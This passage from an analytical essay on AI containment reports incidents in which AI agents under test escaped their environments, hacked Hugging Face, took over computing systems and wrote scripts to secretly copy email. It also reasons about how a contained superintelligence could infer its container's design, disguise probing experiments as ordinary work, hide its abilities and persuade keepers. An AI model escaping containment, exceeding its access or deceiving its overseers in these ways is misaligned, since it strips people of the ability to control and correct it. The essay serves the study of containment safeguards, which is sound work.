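Perhaps these were ordinary setup mistakes that better engineering would prevent. Anthropic takes this view of its own case, calling it "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left machines connected to the internet without either company realizing it, so the models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic writes that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner. It had also switched off the safeguards that come with its public models to measure what the models could do, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behavior.

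OpenAI's agents did have barriers to get past, and the company's detectors worked, but it missed several chances to shut the agents down. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. The tests also ran on shared research systems rather than in a container built for a single purpose.

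But mistakes like these may be the gaps that the rule predicts. An attacker can use a misunderstanding between two companies as well as a subtle flaw in a chip. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths, which a sufficiently capable and persistent agent may find. In these tests, the technology enforced a different boundary from the one the instructions set.

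The record gives this view considerable support. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff who work on such risks full-time, and Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and rebuilt the affected service, but by July 8 agents had regained access to the internet. Anthropic had three cases, the earliest from April, but found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two organizations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

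OpenAI was also dealing with many agents at once. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe an independent investigation which found that around 1,200 agents in separate environments had collaborated and that around 700 took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford conclude that everyone responsible for the most advanced AI is unprepared for what already exists, let alone for what is coming. The breaches are good evidence for that conclusion, but weaker evidence about what a company could build if it put containment first and accepted the trade-offs.

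Both readings can be true of the same incident, since each mistake was avoidable but such mistakes kept happening. The argument about lasting containment depends on how fast they become rarer, and Anthropic's figures can't show how fast that is happening. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many runs had an open connection and on what the models were asked to do, so it doesn't measure the chance that a superintelligence would fail to get out.

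### Lawsuits and later incidents

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 times it lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

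California's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach completely foreseeable and blamed OpenAI for testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper supervision, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and become better at detecting when its models behave in unintended ways. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes similar allegations by a coalition of 15 states. These officials lean toward the first reading, since it would make little sense to blame a company for a breach that no safeguards could have prevented.

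"Loss of control" can mean more than a breach of containment. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September a United Nations scientific panel described it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If an agent gets out and is quickly shut down, it has broken containment, but the breach may not meet that definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell still counts the July breach as a significant loss of control, because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing systems. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed a much less serious case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

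The most informative later case occurred on September 20, according to California's complaint, after OpenAI had hardened its systems. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly noticed within minutes, whereas in the summer it had taken more than three weeks from the June alert to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. Detection was much faster, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could do about a working year's worth of thinking in that time.

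## Whether ignorance of its surroundings holds a superintelligence back

A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person may still not know what is keeping it in. The system in the locked room receives little besides typed questions, so it may not know which operating system it runs on, where the tripwires are, or whether anyone reads its logs. This suggests a defense that doesn't depend on the keepers being clever, because intelligence can't replace missing evidence about the container.

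### How much evidence an escape needs

Suppose that the keepers make 20 yes-or-no choices when they build the container, such as whether a second computer records everything the first one does. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. If they are all equally likely as far as the system knows, it needs 20 bits of evidence to identify the real one. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In general, picking one of 2^*k* equally likely configurations takes *k* bits. A system that has received only *b* bits, where *b* is less than *k*, can still guess, but

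P(correct guess) ≤ 2^(*b* − *k*)

After a superintelligence has learned ten bits, its best guess about the 20 choices has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A more intelligent system can't do better, because the limit holds even for perfect reasoning.

But the configurations are very unlikely to be equally probable. Engineers choose things for reasons, and they copy each other. A system that knows their habits has a good prior, meaning a set of probabilities that it holds before it sees any evidence. If a choice goes the usual way with probability *p*, the average number of bits needed to settle it is

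*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to all 20 choices, assuming that they are independent.

| How often each choice goes the usual way | Bits needed on average | Chance of guessing all 20 with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 9.4 | 12% |
| 99% | 1.6 | 82% |

The bottom row describes a container that people build from standard parts by following standard advice. To get the protection in the top row, the keepers would have to make every choice at random, which is a poor way to choose parts such as the operating system.

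The system also may not need to guess the whole configuration. If an attack depends on only three of the choices, a blind guess succeeds one time in eight, even in the top row.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* gives the best-known argument that very little data can be enough to understand one's surroundings. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. Over a month and a half, people receive about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture of a place with five spatial dimensions. Another picture arrives every ten years, and after the third, physicists have worked out a good part of that place's laws. People eventually conclude that they live in a simulation and that the aliens who run it are not very bright. They plan their escape. From the first conversation with the aliens to the end, three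 days pass for the aliens, or half a billion years of human time.

In the passage that critics quote most, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple. He claims that by the third frame it would be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as its leading one. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

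He accepts that evidence has limits. If each remaining hypothesis implies a definite answer to a yes-or-no question, and yes has probability *q*, the answer eliminates on average 2*q*(1 − *q*) of the probability, which is at most half. He complains that people hear there is a limit and assume it is low. He thinks human scientists come nowhere near it.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 by working through what the frames could show. A single frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds but leaves infinitely many. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its center move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A system could infer from this that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. With three frames, it could see that the apple's speed changes.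 After that, each frame adds less and less, because the 21st frame of a fall contains little that was not in the first 20.

The frames do not show why the apple falls. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples attract each other far too weakly for a webcam to detect, so in the same picture they would appear to fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would each move about the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. Because of an arithmetic error, this figure is about 13 times too small, but the correct distance, about one nanometer, is still too small for a webcam to detect. A gentle breeze pushes on the apples billions of times as hard as they attract each other. Henry Cavendish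 needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts to measure such a force.

Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. It came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun. titotal also tricked readers by asking them to consider how a superintelligence might deduce the theory from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Both pictures were generated by software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

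The two are partly arguing about different claims. titotal disputes that the system would consider general relativity fairly likely, and admits that the passage can be read in other ways. A powerful reasoner could list general relativity as a possible theory before seeing any frames, just by inventing the mathematics, but choosing it over its rivals takes evidence that the frames don't contain. titotal seems to be right about the choosing, which is the step that matters for an escape, because the system has to know which of its possible plans will work.

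### From physics to a container

A preference for simple theories helps a reasoner find the laws of physics, which are few and apply everywhere, but it does not help a system locate a tripwire set by its keepers. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. If the keepers place a tripwire at random, and its position affects nothing the system can observe, the system cannot work out where it is, however long it thinks.

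In other respects the contained system is much better off than the viewer of the apple. People designed its container, so it can use what it knows about people to understand the container. It can also act and observe the results, whereas the viewer can't rerun the film with a heavier apple.

The people in Yudkowsky's story needed two-way contact with the aliens to get out. The aliens taught them to communicate, and the people spent about thirty alien minutes learning the aliens' psychology and persuading them to provide internet access. They needed another five minutes to learn how the aliens' network worked. The story therefore supports the worry about two-way conversation more than the idea that a system could use a few pictures to plan an escape.

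A 2022 contest tested a small part of this question by giving readers two weeks to explain a file of numbers presented as an alien message. They took two days, according to *Alien message contest solution*. A short program had produced the numbers by repeatedly taking two of them, *x* and *y*, and writing down *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, halving any number that got too big. The organizer took the result as some evidence for the power of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format and recorded everything the program did, while a real observer sees only a few measurements of a much larger system. The organizer also noted that the task would have been nearly impossible if the numbers had come from a cryptographic random number generator. So keepers who want a system to stay ignorant of its surroundings should rely more on randomizing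 the data it sees than on making that data unfamiliar.

### Why engineers distrust secret designs

Cryptographers reached a similar conclusion in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs lists six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will.

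He based this on the risk of capture rather than a fear of traitors. If a whole army carries the codebooks or machines that hold the secret, any battle may put one in the enemy's hands. He also limited the principle to systems that many commanders would use for an unlimited time. He thought many ingenious schemes would do for a brief exchange of letters between a few people. A container that a dozen people run for six months is closer to that case, so keeping its design secret is a more reasonable precaution than it would be for a container meant to last forever.

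*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), explains two further advantages of keys. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage, but they can't easily replace a whole design. They can also calculate how hard a randomly generated key is to guess, which they can't do for a design because the difficulty depends on how the attacker thinks. For the same reason, keepers can calculate a number for the top row of the table above but can't tell which of the other rows they are in.

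Secret designs sometimes work. In the draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001), a law professor and former White House privacy official, compares them to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop someone who comes down the path for the first time, but it works badly against people who come back, learn from each attempt or tell their friends. Suppose a programmer sets traps on 11 of the 12 ways to tamper with a program, and each trap permanently disables that copy. A hacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the safe way, but a hacker with 12 copies can try them all.

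Keepers can put a contained system in the position of the hacker with one copy by erasing it after its first mistake. Swire also suggests moving the pits between attacks, so that even a perfect map from the previous attack is useless. But moving the pits only helps if the keepers eventually stop giving the system new attempts. If they restore it after each failure and move the safe path at random, it has a 58 percent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, even though it remembers nothing.

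He also distinguishes between barriers and silent detectors. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. A superintelligence should therefore remain ignorant of silent detectors for longer than it remains ignorant of barriers, provided that its keepers don't reveal what they have seen.

The mathematician Dusko Pavlovic has gone further in defending obscurity. According to *Security By Obscurity*, mikejuk's summary on the technology site Slashdot, he treats security as a game in which the defender gains by withholding information from the opponent and reacting to the opponent's probes. He argues partly that attackers have limited powers of logic and programming, but a superintelligence would be far less limited than the attackers he had in mind.

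### When secrecy helps both sides equally

Hiding a design can also make flaws harder for defenders to find. Anderson proves in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under certain assumptions, this exactly cancels the benefit of hiding it from attackers. If defenders have tested a large system for *t* hours and repaired every bug they found, an attacker who tests the same way finds a remaining bug about *K*/*t* times an hour, where *K* depends on the code's initial quality.

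Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times as hard to find, for both sides. The defenders' *t* hours are worth only *t*/λ hours of open testing, so more bugs remain, and an attacker with the source code would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either, and each of his hours is worth only 1/λ of an hour. He therefore finds them at a rate of

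(1/λ) × (λ*K*/*t*) = *K*/*t*

which is the same as before.

This result doesn't apply if only the system lacks the design. The keepers test with the full design, so their *t* hours are as effective as before, while the system's rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*). Anderson gets the same formula for software whose makers test it with the source code but withhold the code from everyone else. He expects a commercial product to lose this advantage quickly, because thousands of outside users without the code soon do most of the testing. The keepers of a container can avoid this loss by doing all of the testing themselves, with the code.

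The size of the benefit depends on λ. Suppose that *K* is 1, that the keepers have done a million hours of testing, and that the system does 10,000 hours' worth of such testing in each hour it runs. The table shows how long the system takes, on average, to find a bug.

| How much harder ignorance makes the search (λ) | Average time to find a bug |
|---|---|
| 1 (the system knows the design) | 100 hours, or about 4 days |
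| 5 | 500 hours, or about 3 weeks |
| 100 | 10,000 hours, or about 14 months |

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. That would give the keepers a few more weeks in this example, which could matter for a one-month test but not for a container that has to hold for decades. λ is also likely to shrink as the system learns about the container.

His theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that they are independent and of the same general kind, that testers find them at random, and that defenders fix them immediately. A small container might have too few bugs for the formula to mean much, and a superintelligence wouldn't search at random. The assumption about repairs matters most here, because keepers can't fix flaws they can't recognize, and secrecy can only delay the discovery of those flaws.

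### What the system already knows

How ignorant a contained system is depends largely on how its developers trained it.

| Training | What it knows at the start | How it could learn more | Main cost to the keepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Computers, known flaws, human behavior | Conversation, or probing its own machine | Almost no ignorance to rely on |
| Narrow data | One subject, such as protein structures | Clues in the data, or bugs in nearby software | It can help with little else |
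| A simulated world | Whatever its makers put in | Bugs in the simulation, or questions from outside | Its answers may not apply to the real world |

A system trained on human text starts near the bottom row of the first table. Its training text includes manuals for operating systems, reports of old vulnerabilities and accounts of how people deceive each other, and may well include papers on how to contain AI. Its operators can withhold the details of its particular container, but it already has the general knowledge that makes them easy to guess. Developers could try to remove everything about computers from the training text, but much ordinary writing mentions computers, and the resulting system could not write software.

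A system trained only on protein structures would have a much worse prior and might not know that computers or people exist. But the computer it runs on is part of its surroundings, even if nothing in its training data describes it. In the Super Mario illustration, Babcock and colleagues point out that bugs in the game would be as much a part of the system's world as electricity is of ours. If the system used those bugs to reach the server running the game, it might discover humanity and the internet, depending on the server's setup. The training data could also contain clues, since people chose which proteins to measure and which instruments to use.

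Such a system may also not be a superintelligence, since a superintelligence has to be good at finding security flaws. It would need either to learn about computers, which would end its ignorance, or to have enough general ability to work out how they function, in which case its ignorance may not last.

Keepers might instead raise the system in a simulated world with different physics, different history and no hint that anything lies outside. This may be the deepest kind of ignorance, because the system would have false beliefs about its surroundings as well as gaps in its knowledge. titotal observes that people who simulate a falling apple have no reason to include general relativity, so the simulation's inhabitants would have no way to discover it. They might still suspect that they were in a simulation. The simulator is also a large program running on real hardware, and its bugs would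 look to the system like odd laws of nature, which it would have good scientific reasons to investigate.

The simulated world also gets less useful as it gets more misleading. A drug designed with invented chemistry won't cure anyone, but real chemistry can teach the system a lot about the world outside, perhaps including how to build a computer. The keepers' questions can reveal information too, as when a request to treat a particular disease suggests that there are people outside with bodies and laboratories. Keepers could reduce this by asking only about pure mathematics, which need not reveal anything about the container, but they would give up most of the system's possible benefits.

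Keeping the system ignorant of its surroundings is especially hard if its keepers want it to check its own container for flaws, because they have to show it the container's design.

### Experiments that might set off an alarm

Ignorance may protect a container even if the system could eventually learn what it needs to escape. The system may have to run tests to find out which configuration it is in, and any test might alert its keepers. titotal's account of how people discovered the laws of physics supports this, because passive observation was not enough and they had to run experiments that isolated one variable at a time. A contained system runs the same kind of experiment when it tries a strange input to see how the display program responds, and its keepers may be watching.

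Even in *That Alien Message*, people with thousands of years to think decide not to probe their simulation for bugs, because they don't know which experiments might accidentally shut them down. An AI would be in the same position if it could not study its tripwires, as Babcock and colleagues require.

Suppose that each experiment yields at most one bit and has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attempt. A system that needs 20 experiments completes them all unnoticed about 36 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 60 percent for a system that needs ten and about 90 percent for one that needs two. A good prior therefore weakens this defense too, because the system has less to find out. Keepers can counter that by randomizing whatever they can without a drawback, such as which areas of memory contain tripwires. Operating systems already do something similar when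 they randomize where programs sit in memory, so that an attacker can't rely on finding them in the same place as last time.

The system can also learn without visible risk. It can study the questions it receives, notice how long its own calculations take, and think for as long as it is running. It may be able to disguise an experiment as ordinary work, for example by giving an unusual but correct answer that contains the characters it wants to test. The people in Yudkowsky's story used similar methods, and the only difficulty in their final break-in was making it look innocent. Ignorance helps containment most when the system can learn the facts it needs only through actions that look suspicious, and the keepers know which actions those are.

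### What the keepers do not know

Keepers have gaps in their knowledge too, and may not know how capable the system is. Babcock and colleagues warn that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and that the experiment might then run without suitable precautions. The system may also have a reason to hide its abilities. In *That Alien Message*, the people pretend to be stupid once they realize that the aliens have underestimated them.

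The keepers' ignorance is harder to reduce than the system's. The system is uncertain about 20 design choices, but it can list the possible configurations, and each observation can narrow them down. The keepers can't list the possible attacks, and the system they are trying to measure might be altering the measurements.

Keepers may not know about flaws in their own container either, and secrecy tends to make this worse. Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. They had been around for some twenty years, but few people outside the payment industry had paid any attention to their design, and the banks could easily have mistaken the lack of published attacks for a sign of security. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

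The keepers have one advantage in that they can test the container as recklessly as they like before the system is inside it, without an alarm stopping them. They would find more flaws with help from many outside experts, as cryptographers do with ciphers. But if they publish the design for those experts to study, it may end up in the training data of the system they want to contain.

The keepers could let selected experts examine the design in confidence, or publish it and keep it out of the training data, though a leak would be hard to reverse in either case. It is safer to follow Kerckhoffs, publish the design, assume that the system knows it, and keep secret only what the keepers choose at random and can change after every run. This protects a password or the position of a tripwire, but not the display program, where a flaw remains usable until somebody finds and fixes it.

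## Security problems with a ceiling that intelligence cannot raise

If the keepers choose a password by tossing a coin 40 times, a superintelligence can guess it no better than anyone else. With three guesses, its chance is at most 3 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 370 billion. More intelligence can't improve those odds, so the task has a ceiling. To claim a very low risk of escape, the keepers need limits like this one, because tests against weaker opponents can't support that claim.

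In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give two reasons why a superintelligence might do hardly better than a person at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that neither can do it well. The hard tasks could protect a container, but only if the ceiling on success is low. Having to guess a single coin toss would be poor protection, because any attacker would succeed half the time.

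A ceiling can come from the rules of a game, from missing information, from the amount of computation a task needs, or from physics.

### Checkers and the one-time pad

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A player who always follows the strategy in the proof can't lose, however intelligent the opponent is. This ceiling on the opponent's result comes from the rules alone, and both players can see the full state of the game.

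The one-time pad, a very simple cipher, has a ceiling because the attacker lacks information. Alice and Bob share a key of *n* random bits, as long as the message, and use it only once. To encrypt, Alice flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Bob flips the same bits again to recover the message.

The proof that this works is short. For any message *m* and any ciphertext *c* of the same length, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*. Since all 2^*n* keys are equally likely, the chance that Alice's message produces *c* is 1/2^*n*, whichever message she sends. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she sent *m*, given that the eavesdropper sees *c*, is

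P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × 2^−*n* / (sum of P(*m*′) × 2^−*n* over all messages *m*′) = P(*m*)

which is what it was before he saw anything. He learns only the length. A four-letter ciphertext could stand for OPEN or SHUT, and more thought can't tell him which, because the ciphertext contains no evidence either way. Alice can hide the length as well by making all her messages equally long.

The proof covers reading a message but not changing it. An attacker who knows that Alice wrote SHUT can flip exactly the bits that turn it into OPEN. To prevent this, Alice and Bob need a second random secret, which Alice uses to compute a tag for the message and Bob uses to check it. The attacker's chance of forging the tag also has a proven ceiling, which falls as the tag gets longer.

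### Trying every key

Most ciphers reuse a short key. A common length is 256 bits, which gives 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one after another.

Physics puts a price on this. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, slightly above the temperature of empty space, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. If the attacker erases just one bit for each key, trying them all takes

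1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

The Sun puts out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so trying every key would use more than 10²⁰ years of its output. That equals the total output of about 27 billion Suns over ten billion years. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, which only halves the energy needed.

Counting one erased bit per key favors the attacker, since any real test of a key erases far more. But the calculation also assumes that the computer erases bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough information to run every step backward, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such steps. The steps would still take time. A trillion reversible computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to test every key.

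A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm finds one key among *N* in about 0.8 × √*N* steps, so a 256-bit key takes roughly as many steps as an ordinary search for a 128-bit one. The steps have to run one after another, so a million quantum computers working together are only a thousand times as fast as one. The table assumes a single machine that takes a billion steps a second, which is very fast because each step includes running the whole cipher.

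| Key length | Least energy to try every key at 3 kelvin | Time for a quantum search |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10¹⁶ joules | 460 years |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules | 8 × 10²¹ years |

The shorter key has only a weak ceiling. The world's power stations generate the minimum energy, 10¹⁶ joules, in under an hour, although real computers use vastly more than that. A million quantum computers would cut the 460 years to less than six months.

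A contained system has far fewer resources. Suppose its computer runs at room temperature and draws one megawatt. Even if the computer operated exactly at Landauer's bound and did nothing else, it would take about 31,000 years to try every 128-bit key. The keepers control the power supply and the choice of chips, so they can rule out both quantum and reversible hardware. As long as containment lasts, it therefore lowers the ceiling on what the system can compute.

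### Signal speed and chaos

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. Engineers can build a lock that relies on this limit. It sends out a random question and accepts the reply only if it arrives within 20 nanoseconds. Light can travel six meters in that time, so whatever replied must be within three meters. A superintelligence on another continent can't open the lock by thinking faster, but it could use a device that someone left beside the door.

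Heninger and Johnson write mainly about chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of a chaotic future. Knowledge is always approximate, they argue, because instruments have finite precision, outside forces interfere, and quantum uncertainty sets a minimum error. They report that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

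Better measurements extend a forecast only slowly. If an error starts at size *δ*, doubles every *d* days, and makes the forecast useless at size *Δ*, the forecast lasts

*t* = *d* × log₂(*Δ*/*δ*)

If errors double every two days and start at 1/32 of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts ten days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it to about 30 days, and measurements a million times as precise to about 50.

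Limits on prediction might help protect the keepers from manipulation. Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behavior are impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control of a person. But they say nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

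In a LessWrong comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader objects that intelligent agents steer as well as predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball out of the regions where its path is chaotic. Similarly, a system talking with a keeper can adjust to each reply, so it needn't foresee the tenth reply before it writes the first message. Chaos should give a keeper more protection from a system that sends one message and gets no answer. But Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic process are often predictable, so even a system that can't tell how a particular keeper will react may know that, say, one keeper in 20 gives in.

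Chaos helps the keepers more reliably as a source of secrets. They can make keys from electrical noise that nobody can predict, and the one-time pad depends on such keys.

### RAND's hypothesis

Most writers on these limits use them to argue about how powerful AI could become. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) instead hypothesize that some of them could support reliable safeguards. They draw on earlier RAND work that identified limits even a superintelligence can't overcome, and choose limits from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

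They borrow a four-part scheme from security engineering. A primitive is a basic building block based on mathematics or physics. A protocol defines how the primitives interact. Practices keep the protocol usable for real people, and a threat model specifies what the attacker can do. The threat model is useful in this debate because writing one requires people to state which powers they assume the superintelligence has.

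RAND's example has Alice sending a message to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's assumed powers grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add safeguards to match. They move the key off any connected computer, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they resort to a one-time pad made from true randomness. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each safeguard to make AIvan use more time, computation or energy, and to raise the chance that someone notices the AI, though they do not claim that the result is perfect.

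The last step is the most convincing, because no amount of computation can break the pad. New physics would matter only if it let AIvan predict the random key or reach the places where Alice and Bob keep it. The key must be as long as the message, but this usual drawback is minor for a few keepers who can meet, since a one-terabyte drive of random bits is enough for more than 300 million pages of text.

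AIvan, however, is an outsider who wants to read a secret, whereas a contained system writes the messages that its keepers worry about. Encrypting a harmful answer does not protect the keeper who decrypts it. The pad can protect what the keepers tell each other, and random keys can protect whatever they lock, such as the controls for changing the container.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater also consider that a system could get around the protocol by persuading people. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and suggest dividing secrets among several people. If one keeper holds a random string and another holds that string combined with the key, as in a one-time pad, neither has any information about the key, so persuading only one of them cannot reveal it, however intelligent the system is. Nobody has shown a similar ceiling on the system's ability to persuade both. If it has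 a 10 percent chance of persuading each keeper, it persuades both 1 percent of the time when the chances are independent, but up to 10 percent of the time if the same argument works on both.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this part of the RAND report but argues that most of the other safeguards are weak. It quotes the report as saying that many existing safeguards against people "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", but points out that the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap and that people can manipulate their way past shielding and cryptography. It adds that limiting bandwidth may not help if an attacker needs very little of it, and that RAND's repeated security reviews may take years, which would be too slow if AI improved quickly.

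Stuxnet crossed the air gap on removable drives that people carried, which broke no law of physics. The example is therefore weak evidence against such limits, but it is strong evidence that we shouldn't assume a safeguard is as hard to defeat as the limit it relies on. The commentary seems right about this, and the quoted sentence is stronger than the limits justify.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

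Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, proposes something similar in Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025). He complains that people attribute godlike powers to a superintelligence because "intelligence" has no technical meaning that would let anyone calculate its limits. Computer scientists do have a theory of hardness, which classifies problems by the resources that any solution would need. Adams would build obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do for attackers, and thinks that an AI would often run into hard problems even without such a plan.

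Adams's examples include finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. The yes-or-no version of this problem, whether there is a tour shorter than a given length, belongs to a family called NP-complete problems. Proposed solutions to these problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them. An efficient method for one would work for all of them. Computer scientists overwhelmingly believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved it.

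Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure doesn't depend on any conjecture. The key-search calculation for a 256-bit cipher holds only for an attacker who tries keys blindly. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut, and greater intelligence should help an attacker find one. SIKE, a cipher designed to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of a US government competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 using mathematics that had existed for decades. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

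SIKE was a young design. The best-known ciphers have withstood far more scrutiny, so a shortcut that makes them easy to break would surprise nearly everyone. Keepers who rely on such a cipher are still assuming that no shortcut exists, though the assumption is well supported. A one-time pad doesn't need this assumption, because its secrecy is mathematically proven as long as the keepers meet the proof's conditions.

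Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make ciphers secure. It would show only that, for certain problems, every efficient method fails on some cases, which might be rare. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* shows how little the worst case can matter. People have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Programs routinely solve logic problems from the same family with millions of variables. People can also accept an approximate answer, use a method that is occasionally wrong, or change the problem to an easier one.

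These examples undermine Adams's suggestion that natural problems will contain an AI by themselves. An AI that plans a journey rarely needs the perfect route. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. That claim is too broad if it covers cryptography. A cipher's designers try to make nearly every key hard to find at one fixed size, and an approximate key is useless. However, they have no proof that they have succeeded.

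Branwen also says that arguments from complexity usually hold the AI's resources fixed, whereas a powerful agent can get more computers. He allows that this might not apply to an AI permanently confined to one computer, but asks how intelligent such an AI could be if it can't get out. He is assuming that a sufficiently intelligent AI could get out, which is the point in dispute in an argument about containment. Until the AI gets out, its keepers decide how many computers it has.

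### Going around the cipher

Attackers seldom need to solve the hard mathematical problem behind a system's encryption. Branwen lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks attributed to the US National Security Agency. The agency intercepted computers in the mail and added hardware to them. It tapped private cables between data centers, where companies sent data unencrypted. It stole keys or obtained them by legal order. It also attacked numbers that many systems shared, so that one very large calculation broke them all. Branwen thinks the exact difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

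The randomness used to generate a key is an especially good target. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty edit to a cryptographic library in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size. The keys were still full length, but an attacker could generate all of them on an ordinary computer and try each one, so the calculation about the Sun did not apply.

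One-time pads fail in the same way when people don't follow the rules. During the Second World War, a Soviet office printed some pages of its pads twice. If Alice uses the same key for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts so that the key cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two messages that he can often untangle. American codebreakers read at least part of about 3,000 Soviet messages because of this mistake. Shannon's proof still holds, because it assumes that each key is used only once.

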